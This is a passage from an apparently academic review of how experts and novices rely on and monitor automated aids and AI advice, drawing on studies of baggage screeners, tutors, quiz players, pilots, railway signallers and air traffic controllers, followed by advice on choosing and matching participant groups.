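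The estimates do not clearly show that students followed the aid more than screeners did. The aid's alarms raised students' agreement by more percentage points, but students would also have rejected more of those alarms without the aid. As a share of the alarms that each group would otherwise have rejected, the increase was 26% to 37% for screeners and 26% to 29% for students.

These figures are rough because different people were tested with and without the aid, the groups were small, and averages of *d′* and *c* don't convert exactly into average hit rates. The same method, applied to the groups that had the aid, predicts 69–75% agreement with alarms for screeners and 57–61% for students, close to the measured 76% and 58%. The method therefore seems accurate enough to explain an 18-point gap, but not to show which group the aid influenced slightly more.

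The changes in *c* also suggest that the aid influenced both groups similarly. It made both more willing to report a weapon, and the size of the change didn't differ significantly between them. The screeners' hit rate rose from about 76% to 84%, while their false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 9%. These changes nearly cancelled out in *d′*, so the aid seemed to help the screeners very little. They wouldn't have started rejecting more bags if they had only used the aid to confirm decisions they had already made.

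Three of the 15 screeners with the aid left it off throughout, while all 15 students used it. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance, but it is the best sign in this experiment that some professionals don't want such an aid. The agreement figures exclude these three screeners, who were the experts who relied on the aid least.

The agreement figures also combine good and bad advice. If the aid frames a hairbrush and a screener ignores the frame, finds a knife elsewhere in the bag and clicks "Not OK", she counts as having agreed with the aid. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Overall agreement can't measure that ability.

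By one standard, the students relied on the aid too little, so it is hard to describe them as novices who trusted a machine too much. Someone who copied every message from the aid would have sorted about 88% to 93% of the bags correctly, depending on how its reliability is interpreted, while students with the aid managed about 76%. Copying would sometimes have meant marking the wrong object, but at an airport a person would then search the bag by hand and probably find the weapon. The students can't be blamed for relying on the aid too little, since nobody told them how good it was.

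### Tutors and lay people

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on judging praise, each participant worked both with and without the AI, which makes the baseline easier to find. Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the lay people. The table shows how often each group answered wrongly, first without AI and then with the AI's verdict but no explanation.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
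|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got wrong: errors without seeing its verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Cases the AI got wrong: errors after seeing it | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Cases the AI got right: errors without seeing its verdict | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Cases the AI got right: errors after seeing it | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The researchers count errors after wrong advice as over-reliance, and tutors erred in 66% of the cases where the advice was wrong. But they erred on about 52% of such cases without any advice, so the wrong verdicts raised their error rate by only about 14 percentage points, compared with 22 for lay people. Correct verdicts lowered the error rate by about 5 points for tutors and 9 for lay people. The AI therefore influenced lay people more whether it was right or wrong, which fits the common claim that experts follow automated advice less.

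The difference in influence is less certain than the difference in errors. The two groups differed significantly only after seeing the verdict, but that doesn't directly test whether the verdict affected them differently. Each participant also saw only four wrong verdicts in each set of 20.

If the difference is real, greater skill can't explain it. Chen and colleagues suggest that tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. But the tutors were also younger. They averaged 22 years old, so many may have been students themselves, while the lay people averaged 39 and came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone had completed the same short training on effective praise, so the lay people were trained novices.

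The tutors' reluctance also depended on how the AI presented its advice. When the AI gave written reasons, tutors erred on 75.0% of the cases it got wrong, and lay people on 79.7%. On the cases it got right, tutors erred on 15.6% and lay people on 11.5%. Neither difference between the groups was significant. Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether or not it was correct, which reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance.

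### Expert quiz players

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with more obvious expertise. They ran two quiz tournaments with 23 players, who had competed for an average of 3.2 years and formed nine teams. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with confidence scores and short explanations. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AIs' answers or give a new one.

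The questions were deliberately hard for both people and AI. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, so they made very good use of the help.

When a team was wrong and at least one AI had the right answer, the team kept its own answer in 3.9% of cases. When a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases. Gor and colleagues conclude that these experts under-relied on AI more than they over-relied on it.

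Their more detailed figures make that conclusion doubtful. In 820 of the 998 cases in which a team could have under-relied, it was unsure of its own answer, which makes help easier to accept. Teams that were confident and wrong kept their answer in 16.9% of cases. There were only 31 cases in which a single AI shared the team's mistake, but teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them, which is about half of all the under-reliance in the tournaments.

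The rate of over-reliance was low partly because, when a team was right, at least one AI usually gave the same answer, so the team had little reason to switch. A fairer comparison includes only the cases in which a team was confident and neither AI agreed with it. In those cases, teams kept a wrong answer 8.3% of the time and gave up a right one 8.9% of the time. This comparison shows no sign that teams favoured their own judgment too much, although the second figure represents only five cases out of 56.

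The same players often trusted an AI for too long in another part of the game, where an AI could answer without consulting its team and a wrong answer could cost the team points. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted an AI with the best possible timing for someone who knew all the answers in advance. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. Some delay is reasonable, because a team usually has to see an AI fail before it has a reason to mute it. But people who were generally prejudiced against AI advice would presumably have muted more of their AI teammates too early.

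Practice with the AIs seems to have helped. When a team's two AIs disagreed, the team picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Since the players were already experienced at the start, this improvement probably came more from experience with the system than from domain expertise.

The tournaments had no novice teams, so they can't show whether experts under-rely more than other people. One strong team tended to under-rely and one weak team to over-rely, which hints at such a pattern, but with only nine teams this evidence is little more than anecdotal.

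### People who consider themselves experts

Some studies of expertise rely on participants' self-ratings instead of recruiting experts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants assessed used-car listings, and the researchers measured expertise with a single question about how familiar people were with judging used-car prices. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* states that it also uses self-ratings. It classified as experts the 115 of 455 online participants who rated their own financial skills highest on three questions.

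Participants in that experiment made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to get. They chose an option, usually saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. Among participants who got AI advice on every decision, self-rated experts switched to the AI's recommendation 38.2% of the time, while the others did so 73.4% of the time.

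This gap is much larger than the one between tutors and lay people, but part of it may be harmless, because each decision had two good options and a participant who had already picked one gained nothing by switching to the other. Final accuracy is more informative. On the last two decisions, the self-rated experts improved from 65% to 78% after seeing the advice, while the others improved from 61% to 90%, so the self-rated experts must have rejected a lot of useful advice.

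They differed from the others more in confidence than in skill. Before seeing the advice on these decisions, they rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for the others, although their choices were only four points more accurate. An experienced financial adviser might be just as confident and have better reason to be, and this experiment can't show how such a person would respond to the advice.

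The experiment mainly tested what happens when an AI sometimes gives no advice. For a second group, the AI gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions. Self-rated experts in that group accepted its later recommendations 53.3% of the time, 15 percentage points more than self-rated experts who had received advice every time. The researchers think that constant advice is tiring for people who have to weigh it against a firm opinion of their own. But in their analysis, lower mental effort accounts for only about two of the 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. People's willingness to follow advice depended on how the AI behaved as well as on how expert they felt.

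The evidence that experts rely too little on automated advice is thus strongest for people who were confident or professionally trained but not much more accurate than others. It is weaker for experts who were clearly more skilled. The screeners responded to their aid about as much as students did, and in the Swedish eardrum study the most experienced doctors accepted correct advice more often than medical students did. These studies are too few and their tasks too different to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to assume that skilled professionals will ignore good advice just because confident amateurs do.

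### Stated trust and actual use

Chavaillaz and colleagues measured both how much people trusted an aid and what they did with it. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire with statements such as "The system is reliable". On a scale from 1 to 7, screeners gave the aid an average of 4.27 and students 3.95, which wasn't a significant difference. With 15 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

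Among the students, those who trusted the aid more also agreed more with its alarms (a correlation of 0.56). Among the 12 screeners who used it, the correlation was −0.06. With only 12 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this result doesn't establish that experts' behaviour is unrelated to their trust. The difference between the two groups' correlations could also be due to chance. In both groups, trust was unrelated to agreement with "No target", perhaps because nearly everyone agreed with that message nearly all the time.

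People can trust automated advice more and still follow it less. In the finance experiment, among participants who always received advice, self-rated experts rated their confidence in the last two recommendations at an average of 78 out of 100, compared with 69 for the others, yet followed them about half as often. Across all participants, people accepted a recommendation more often when they had more confidence in it. But self-rated experts also had more confidence in their own answers, and people choosing between two answers have to compare them. For example, someone who gives the AI 78 and herself 85 has a reason to keep her own answer, even though she has more confidence in the AI than someone who gives it 69 but has a reason to switch because she gives herself only 45.

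In the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, Army aviators' stated trust didn't predict how much they used automation. The aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, first answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each of four five-minute sessions, they completed the same 12-item questionnaire as the baggage screeners. Aviators with a stronger tendency to trust automation gave the automation in the experiment higher ratings, but neither questionnaire predicted whether they turned it on unprompted or accepted a prompt to use it.

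This is plausible because the questionnaires asked about automation in general or about a whole session, while the aviators had to decide whether they needed help at a particular moment. A pilot can trust an autopilot completely and still steer by hand when she has nothing else to do. She may also turn on automation she distrusts because she can't manage four tasks at once.

How much people use automation isn't a reliable measure of trust either. The aviators used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, although the 70% version made three times as many errors. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, or both versions may have seemed good enough to people with too much to do.

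## Whether experts monitor automation differently

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long while an aid is running, which trust ratings and agreement rates don't show. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, the aid failed to predict a conflict. The controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it, while those who caught it had not.

How much a controller monitors without the aid is a rough standard for how much she should monitor with it. By that standard, controllers with the same qualifications and the same aid differed. Some kept monitoring for themselves while others left part of the monitoring to the aid, a difference that an average across experts would hide.

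The result doesn't show why the controllers differed. The experiment didn't control how much they looked at the radar, and with only one conflict to find, tiredness or bad luck could have played a part. But the radar showed the conflict that the aid had missed, so looking at the radar less plausibly made controllers more likely to miss it too. Bruder, Weber and Hasse (2016), in *To look and (not) see*, also found that eye movements differed between people who detected an automation failure and people who missed it.

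A controller may also look at the traffic less without being complacent. *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) examines why aircraft in Swedish airspace came too close together in 2011 and 2012 even though a conflict-detection tool was working as designed. It suggests that checking the possible conflicts the tool lists may leave controllers less time to search for conflicts themselves. If so, a controller who checks every warning could still miss a conflict that the tool hasn't listed.

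### Knowing what should happen next

Experts might look at the same instruments as beginners but have better reasons for looking. In the NASA report *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) argue that monitoring is mainly about making sense of a situation rather than moving the eyes around the instruments in a set order. A pilot combines general knowledge of aircraft, autopilots and weather with the current readings to understand what the aircraft is doing and what it should do next. She then knows which instruments matter at the moment and roughly what they should show, and she looks for an explanation when a reading surprises her.

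For example, suppose an airliner is flying at 31,000 feet and has to cross a certain point at or below 16,000 feet, but air traffic control asks the crew to delay their descent. By a common rule of thumb, an airliner needs about three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so this descent will take about 45 nautical miles. An experienced pilot can work out the last place where the descent can begin. She then watches how close the aircraft is to that place, and she watches the wind, because a tailwind makes the descent harder. A student could read every display correctly and see nothing wrong as the aircraft flew past that place.

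The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed a mathematical model in which people look at an instrument more if it is conspicuous, changes often, takes little effort to look at, or provides valuable information for the task. Mumaw and colleagues point out that only the last of these depends on the person. Students should therefore be able to learn to watch a fast-moving pointer about as well as pilots do, but pilots' knowledge should give them a larger advantage when an instrument's importance depends on what is happening in the flight. Pilots can't use their knowledge of flying to predict which dial will fail next on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery.

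Mumaw and colleagues based their examples on interviews with ten highly experienced pilots, with no beginners for comparison. The pilots may have described their thinking as more orderly than it is in flight. Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder provide some separate evidence that preparation helps, but not that professionals prepare better. They divide good monitoring into orientation, anticipation, detection and rechecking, the first two of which come before anything has gone wrong. They tested 90 people on an automated system and found that gaze durations during orientation distinguished good monitors from poor ones.

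### Where more and less experienced pilots look

Mumaw and colleagues examined six studies behind the claim that experienced pilots take shorter glances at their instruments, and found that the novices in four of them were still in early training, typically with 100 flight hours or fewer. Shorter glances may therefore distinguish competent pilots from beginners but not captains from first officers.

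Experience also seems to change which instruments pilots consult. Mumaw and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Bellenkes and colleagues in which experienced pilots who were changing altitude also looked at their airspeed, which a climb can reduce. In a 2008 study by Schriver and colleagues, experienced pilots looked more at the most informative cues when something had failed. Both studies again compared experienced pilots with pilots who had very little flying time. Khoo and Mosier (2005) found that more experienced regional airline pilots used a wider range of information to deal with an abnormal situation, although the pilots worked with a web-based display instead of a realistic simulator.

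Other researchers compared airline pilots who performed a task well with those who performed it badly. The table shows three of the experiments that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed. Attitude here means the aircraft's angle relative to the horizon, and a go-around means breaking off a landing and climbing away.

| Task | Better performers | How their looking differed |
|---|---|---|
| Approach flown by hand | 4 of 20 pilots | More at attitude and at the indicators of the correct approach path |
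| Approach on autopilot that required a go-around | 5 of 10 pilots | Less at attitude, more at the navigation display |
| Approach followed by an unexpected go-around | 6 of 12 crews | The monitoring pilot looked at airspeed 19% of the time, compared with under 12% in other crews |

Looking at attitude (the aircraft's angle) was associated with good performance in the first experiment and poor performance in the second. The right place to look may depend on the task. A pilot flying by hand needs to watch attitude constantly, while a pilot using the autopilot may have more reason to check where the aircraft is going. However, the groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing how well people had flown. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that eye tracking has not yet produced a general description of expert monitoring.

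Looking at the right instrument doesn't guarantee the right response either. The main example in Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* is a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, who tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers arranged for the autopilot to be in a mode that wouldn't start the descent automatically. Only four pilots made sure the correct mode was on in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label for the wrong mode but did nothing about it. The remaining seven either didn't look at it or had gaps in their eye-tracking data.

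Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the pilots may not have registered which mode they were looking at, or may not have known how it worked. A researcher who only counted glances would have concluded that those nine pilots monitored well.

Experienced pilots can rely on their expectations instead of looking. Mumaw and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues in which six airline crews flew 12 simulated flights. Company policy required the pilots to check each change of autopilot mode on the display and then call it out. They made 146 callouts, but 114 of them without first looking at the display. They presumably called out what they expected to see. This is usually harmless, because the autopilot usually does what an experienced pilot expects, but a callout made without looking can't reveal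 that the autopilot has done something else.

### How airline pilots guard against complacency

Many airline pilots know they may become complacent and have their own ways of preventing it. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots of highly automated aircraft at a major airline, about 77% of whom had flown their current type for more than two years. Many said they had developed these methods independently of their training.

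The most common habit was to be deliberately suspicious of the automation. One pilot treated it like a student pilot, and another assumed that it would fail to level off at the right altitude. Some paid particular attention when the autopilot changed modes, because they had often seen errors then. Others said each mode aloud, asked the other pilot to confirm an entry, or compared the computer's fuel and arrival figures with their own. Some chose simpler autopilot modes that kept them more involved, and 85.3% of the sample flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed.

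Students in a typical experiment, working alone with automation they can't switch off, have little chance to use such habits. But the survey can't show that the habits work, because Bhana recorded what pilots reported, not how many failures they caught. One respondent, a check pilot with 36 years' experience in jets, wrote that most of the pilots he or she flew with didn't back up the automation with raw data. Two experiments also give reason to doubt some of the methods. The crews in Björklund and colleagues' experiment called out modes without looking at them, and the students in Skitka's experiment missed failures even though they underestimated their aid's reliability. Suspicion helps only if it makes a person check and she can recognize an error when she does.

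### Railway signallers and a system they know well

The automation in laboratory experiments is usually new to the participants. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, instead watched 21 British railway signallers working with a system they had each used for at least five years. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set the route for each train and decides which of two late trains should go first. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict when to step in. They can set a route before ARS does, or turn ARS off for part of the track.

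An observer sat with each signaller from 4:30 to 6 p.m. and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. Monitoring meant only watching the screens, and was classed as active if the signaller was sitting up and passive if he was sitting back. Intervention meant using the trackerball or keyboard to control trains or to query ARS. Quiet time was anything unrelated to the current signalling, such as reading a newspaper, chatting or making tea. Balfe and colleagues made 24 observations and happened to observe three signallers twice.

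| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervention | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communication | 8% | 0.4–21% |

The observer always came at the same time of day, so signallers at the same workstation had nearly identical traffic, but they behaved very differently. Even those with a lot of quiet time kept returning to the screens, and nobody left the workstation for more than three minutes. They tended to sit up and watch actively between interventions and to sit back during quieter spells. Balfe and colleagues think this pattern may be an efficient way to save effort. Signallers often intervened after a passive spell, so they were evidently still taking in some information. But posture is a crude measure of attention, and the observer couldn't always tell whether a signaller who was leaning back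 was looking at the screens.

Each signaller also rated his agreement with 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened least with those who intervened most, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated it higher for overall trust and for giving information about what it was going to do. Ratings of its competence didn't differ between the groups. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand.

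A signaller who understands ARS can predict that it will hold a late freight train to let an express pass and so doesn't need to step in, while one who doesn't understand it may do so to be safe. Reliability explains less of these differences, because ARS was highly reliable for everyone. Balfe and colleagues therefore propose that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in such systems may be "fundamentally distinct" from trust in laboratory automation.

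The data are too weak to support that conclusion. After exclusions, the analysis covered 19 signallers, and the main comparison was between eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The 19 statements and three activities (monitoring, intervention and quiet time) allowed 57 comparisons. If the groups were alike, about three would be significant by chance, but nine were, and the differences all went in the predicted direction. Signallers who thought well of ARS therefore probably did intervene less, but none of the nine results would survive a strict correction for 57 tests.

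The results also do not clearly show that intervening less was more closely related to understanding ARS than to considering it reliable. The signallers who intervened least were also more likely to agree that they could rely on ARS to function as it should. The test statistic was 2.43 for that statement and 2.85 for the statement about understanding with the strongest result, a difference that means little with 13 people.

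The contrast with laboratory studies may also have a simpler explanation. Laboratory researchers often vary how reliable an aid is, so they can see that people trust an unreliable aid less. Balfe and colleagues studied one reliable system, so the signallers differed mostly in how they thought about it. The same kind of trust could produce both results. A better test would have students use a reliable system long enough to learn it, then check whether those who understood it best also intervened least. If they did, trust in the laboratory and on the railway would look much more alike.

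It is also unclear whether the signallers who intervened least were the better monitors. Balfe and colleagues didn't test how well anyone understood ARS or count how many of its poor decisions each signaller missed. Without those measures, an observer can't tell whether a signaller is reading the newspaper because he knows what ARS will do or because he only thinks he knows.

### Safety margins in air traffic control

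Experienced air traffic controllers often intervene when two aircraft would have passed each other safely. In *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2007) showed 36 pairs of aircraft on crossing paths to 13 controllers, who had an average of 15 years' experience, and seven trainees in their first year or so. Participants had prediction tools and decided whether they would intervene. A pair was in conflict if the aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. Both groups always intervened in true conflicts, but the controllers intervened more often than the trainees when the aircraft would pass more than five miles apart.

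Loft and colleagues explain this by how much uncertainty people allow for in an aircraft's speed. Wind and weight can make an aircraft fly faster or slower than predicted. Their model assumes that controllers allow for speeds up to 2% above or below the current one, and trainees up to 1%. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 80 nautical miles in ten minutes, so a controller would allow for an error of 1.6 miles in either direction and a trainee for 0.8. The model matched both groups' decisions well, but the researchers calibrated it to those same decisions, so the match is only weak evidence that people think this way.

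Loft and colleagues suggest that novices may overestimate how accurate prediction tools are. Controllers have seen aircraft arrive early and late, and treat a predicted gap of six miles as a rough estimate. If this explanation is right, the trainees relied more on the tools than the controllers did.

This caution can look like poor judgment when a study scores only accuracy. Loft and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Bisseret in which only 30% of the pairs of aircraft that experts acted on would have come too close. Trainees distinguished conflicts from safe pairs more accurately than the experts did. By that measure, experience seems to have made the controllers worse, but in real traffic a needless course change is much less serious than a missed conflict.

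Stankovic, Rantanen and Ponomarenko (2011) argue in *Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control* that judging the risk of a conflict and deciding to intervene are separate processes. The 14 qualified controllers in their study gave average ratings of 7.3 for risk and 9.3 for intervention, so they seemed willing to act on pairs of aircraft that they didn't consider especially dangerous. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers used the highest of three intervention ratings for each situation. The more experienced controllers gave lower risk ratings than their colleagues and paid more attention to vertical separation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Loft and colleagues, because an experienced controller could see less risk and still want a wider margin.

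These margins affect how controllers use an aid. If an alert sounds only when aircraft are due to pass within five miles, a controller who wants ten will often act before it sounds. She may just have a stricter standard, but acting early might look like distrust of the aid.

*An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* (Borst, Westin and Hilburn, 2012) reports a small test in which three retired air traffic controllers and two aerospace students used the same experimental display. The display marked the headings that would bring an aircraft too close to another, in red if this would happen within five minutes and in yellow if later. The students usually responded to a conflict warning at once and never let aircraft come too close. The controllers often disregarded warnings and steered aircraft into red zones, and they lost the required separation in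 half of the scenarios.

One controller defended flying in the red zones by saying that he or she could judge from the screen that the aircraft would stay far enough apart. The same controller created several conflicts that weren't part of the scenarios. Borst and colleagues speculate that the controllers trusted the display less than the students did and relied on their own judgment instead.

However, the students had important advantages. They already knew the display, which was new to the controllers. The controllers' screen also had a lower resolution, which made distances harder to judge. The simulation ran at four times normal speed, which may have disrupted the controllers' sense of timing. With only five participants, Borst and colleagues rightly did no statistical tests. The result is best read as an example of how people with decades of domain expertise can do worse than students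 who have more experience with the system.

### When expertise changes monitoring

Expertise should change monitoring most when events are predictable and people learn at work what the cues mean. Mumaw and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler (2015), who found that pilots' minds sometimes wander while they monitor, but that pilots may be able to prevent this when they expect a short, important period. An experienced pilot can't concentrate fully for a whole flight, but she knows when those periods will come and can concentrate then, such as in the minutes before a descent. A student watching dials that fail at random can't predict when to concentrate.

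Knowing how an aid fails should help in the same way. The signallers all agreed that ARS worked well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption, so they knew when it needed watching. This knowledge comes from experience with the system, not from general skill at signalling. Someone new to the job could learn how a simple aid fails, while the retired controllers didn't know this about their new display.

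Expertise should help much less with a failure so rare that nobody expects it. In the 747 simulator study, the researchers also changed the displayed autopilot mode three times to one that was wrong for that part of the flight. Mumaw and colleagues report that pilots looked at the wrong mode 31 times but called it out as an error only once. Experience had presumably taught them to expect the display to be right. Some may also have misunderstood the mode, but in either case their experience didn't help them recognize the error.

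Heavy competing work can also prevent experts from using what they know. Any airline pilot knows that airspeed is vital on an approach. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines crew was on approach when a faulty instrument made the aircraft behave unexpectedly. While the pilots were trying to resolve contradictory speedbrake indications and finish a checklist, their airspeed fell too low and the aircraft crashed. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the crew's limited understanding of the autopilot contributed to the distraction.

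No experiment has varied all these conditions with both experts and novices, so they are partly inferred from separate studies. The effect of workload also depends on whether people can anticipate it. Mumaw and colleagues note that skilled crews move other tasks out of a critical period in advance, which leaves them more attention for monitoring. They can prepare this way for a busy descent, but not for a fault that appears during it.

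## How to choose participants and compare the groups fairly

A researcher testing a new aid has to choose participants before she knows how much expertise affects the result. She can choose better by working out which parts of the task require expertise. If she then compares students with professionals, she also has to separate the effect of expertise from the effects of other differences between the groups, and test enough people to detect a difference.

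### The decision ladder

Van Paassen and colleagues divide a task into steps taken from the decision ladder, a diagram by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Going up the ladder, a person notices a signal, identifies the situation and compares it with what should be happening. At the top, the person may have to weigh conflicting goals. Going down, the person decides what to change and then carries out the plan.

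Experts often skip steps. A controller who recognizes a familiar crossing may immediately know which instruction to give, so the diagram includes shortcuts from one side to the other. Novices need enough practice to develop shortcuts for the common situations in the experiment, and researchers should check that the experts' existing shortcuts still work in those situations.

To use the ladder, a researcher marks the steps that the new tool changes, then asks which of them a novice could learn and where an expert's habits would interfere. The table summarizes van Paassen and colleagues' answers for air traffic control.

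| Step | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Can manage, because current displays show traffic clearly | Have little advantage, unlike with raw radar images |
| Gather information | Slower, and may miss things | Efficient if the layout is familiar |
| Identify the situation | Benefit greatly from a display that combines information | See patterns and finer distinctions |
| Compare with the goal | Tend to accept the structure a tool suggests | Have their own idea of orderly traffic and may ignore the tool |
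| Weigh goals, such as whether to divert flights | Lack the necessary knowledge | Needed, along with a realistic simulation |
| Decide what to change | Benefit from a menu of solutions | May reject a menu that lacks their preferred solution |
| Plan the procedure | Can learn a simple one quickly | May find a new one disruptive |
| Carry it out | Need some practice | Rarely affected by differences from real equipment |

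One example is the experiment with a simplified sector and mouse-operated menus, which collected ratings of how demanding the traffic was. The screen displayed each aircraft's exit point, so participants had less planning to do. The researchers also rescaled the ratings, which largely removed differences between the groups. Experts still arranged the traffic in a more regular pattern, while less experienced participants sent more aircraft straight to their exits. Both groups' ratings were suitable for measuring how demanding the traffic was, but students would have been a poor choice for an experiment on how controllers organize traffic.

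Van Paassen and colleagues designed the method for evaluating displays. In an experiment on reliance, the researcher should also find the step at which a participant could catch the aid's error. Suppose an aid resolves a conflict by recommending a turn that would bring the aircraft too close to a third aircraft. A trained student could see this on the screen. If the aid instead recommends a climb that the aircraft is too heavy to make, the student probably couldn't recognize the error. Only an experiment with controllers could show how often controllers would catch it.

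The ladder is a checklist, and van Paassen and colleagues support it by applying it to past experiments, mostly from their own research group. They don't test whether it predicts where students and experts will differ. It may also be hard to tell which steps experts take. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, observed controllers at work and drew flowcharts of how they detect and resolve conflicts. An experiment to find the most demanding paths through the flowcharts was difficult because controllers often took shortcuts and did several things at once.

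### Age

The baggage screeners tested by Chavaillaz and colleagues were about 46 years old on average, and the students about 26, so any difference between the groups could come from age as well as expertise. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* summarizes earlier research in which older adults tended to depend too much on automation and suffered more from its errors, possibly because of declining working memory. If age made the screeners rely on the aid more and expertise made them rely on it less, the age difference could hide the effect of expertise.

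Research on older adults often involves people past retirement age, so it may not apply to a 46-year-old. Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019), in *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, tested 112 airport screeners with an average age of 44. The older screeners took longer over X-ray images (a correlation of 0.48) but were about as good at detecting weapons (−0.05). However, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* mentions some evidence that detection declines modestly with age. Matching groups by age is therefore more important when comparing response times than when comparing detection rates.

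Chavaillaz and colleagues could have made their groups more alike in age, because the students were aged 18 to 54 and the screeners 24 to 60. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 experts aged 34 to 51 with 10 student controllers aged 20 to 26. These age ranges don't overlap, so no statistical correction can separate age from experience.

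A better but more expensive design includes people of several ages at each level of expertise. In *The influence of expertise and task factors on age differences* (2001), young, middle-aged and older pilots and non-pilots listened to air traffic control messages and read them back. Pilots were more accurate than non-pilots, and younger people were more accurate than older people. The age difference was no smaller among pilots. An experiment on reliance could test the same six groups with and without an aid.

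However, matching can go too far. A 46-year-old undergraduate may have had another career and be unlike most students. Matching students and professionals on how well they do the task without the aid would be worse, because it would remove much of the expertise the researcher wants to study.

### Selection and training

Professionals may differ from students because of how they were selected as well as how they were trained. Hättenschwiler and colleagues note that many European airports test screener applicants' visual abilities before hiring them. If people with good visual abilities also notice an aid's errors more easily, screeners could outperform students even if their training had no effect.

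Hättenschwiler and colleagues gave airport security screeners and 128 students tests of visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed. Neither group had an automated aid. The screeners scored no higher than the students on these tests, and clearly lower on processing speed. The groups were equally good at finding a perfectly formed letter T among similar shapes. But the screeners were much better at finding guns and knives in X-ray images, averaging 2.6 to the students' 1.6 on a measure similar to *d′*. Training and experience are therefore a more likely explanation for the screeners' advantage than general visual ability, although airports may also select for abilities that the researchers didn't measure.

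Another solution is to test people who have passed the same selection but are at different stages of training. Applicants who have been accepted but haven't started training are especially useful, because they resemble professionals in everything that the employer selects for. The researcher can test them again after training and compare each person's two results. Because people often do better the second time they take a test, the study also needs a group that takes both tests before training.

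Comparing several levels of experience is more informative than comparing two. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes an experiment in which 31 air traffic controllers at three levels of expertise chose the best order for aircraft to arrive. Average scores were 3.82 for novices, 4.30 for the intermediate group and 4.63 for experts. This steady rise is easier to attribute to experience than a single difference between undergraduates and employees, but age usually rises with experience too, so it could also explain the result.

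The stages must also cover the period in which people learn most. Hättenschwiler and colleagues cite research in which screeners improved most during about the first 40 hours of training. The screeners in their own study all had more than two years' training and experience, and years on the job weren't significantly related to performance. A researcher who compared screeners with three and ten years' experience might wrongly conclude that expertise doesn't matter.

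### Motivation, pay and familiarity

Professionals may try harder than students because they take pride in their work or worry that their employer will see the results. They may also try less hard because the simulation looks like a toy. Either could change how often they check an aid's answers. Researchers can promise both groups confidentiality, test them in similar rooms and pay the same bonus for correct answers. But a $20 bonus means more to most students than to an airline captain, so the groups may still not try equally hard.

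A neutral task can reveal differences in effort. Hättenschwiler and colleagues included a letter search for another reason, but students and professionals were equally accurate at it and had similar response times, which suggests that the students weren't simply less motivated. If the professionals had also been better at finding letters, their advantage on X-rays would have been harder to attribute to expertise.

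Familiarity with the aid can also create a difference between the groups. In one setting, Chavaillaz and colleagues' aid drew a red frame around a suspicious item, much like the equipment at most international airports. The screeners may have brought habits from that equipment, which may not have suited an aid that was only 75% reliable. Researchers can reduce this problem by using an aid that is new to everyone, recording what similar aids people have used, and giving both groups the same practice with its successes and failures. The results will then apply to professionals who are new to the aid. A longer study is needed to find out what happens once they know it well.

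Finally, a task may be too simple for professionals to use their knowledge, or so hard for students that the aid's failures can hardly lower their performance. Using trained novices partly solves the second problem, and testing all participants without the aid shows whether either problem remains.

In a pre-test with 128 X-ray images, Chavaillaz and colleagues also found that, within each group, participants about to get the aid did no better than the rest. They therefore left these scores out of their main analysis. Including them could still have made the results more precise by removing some of the variation due to differences in natural search ability.

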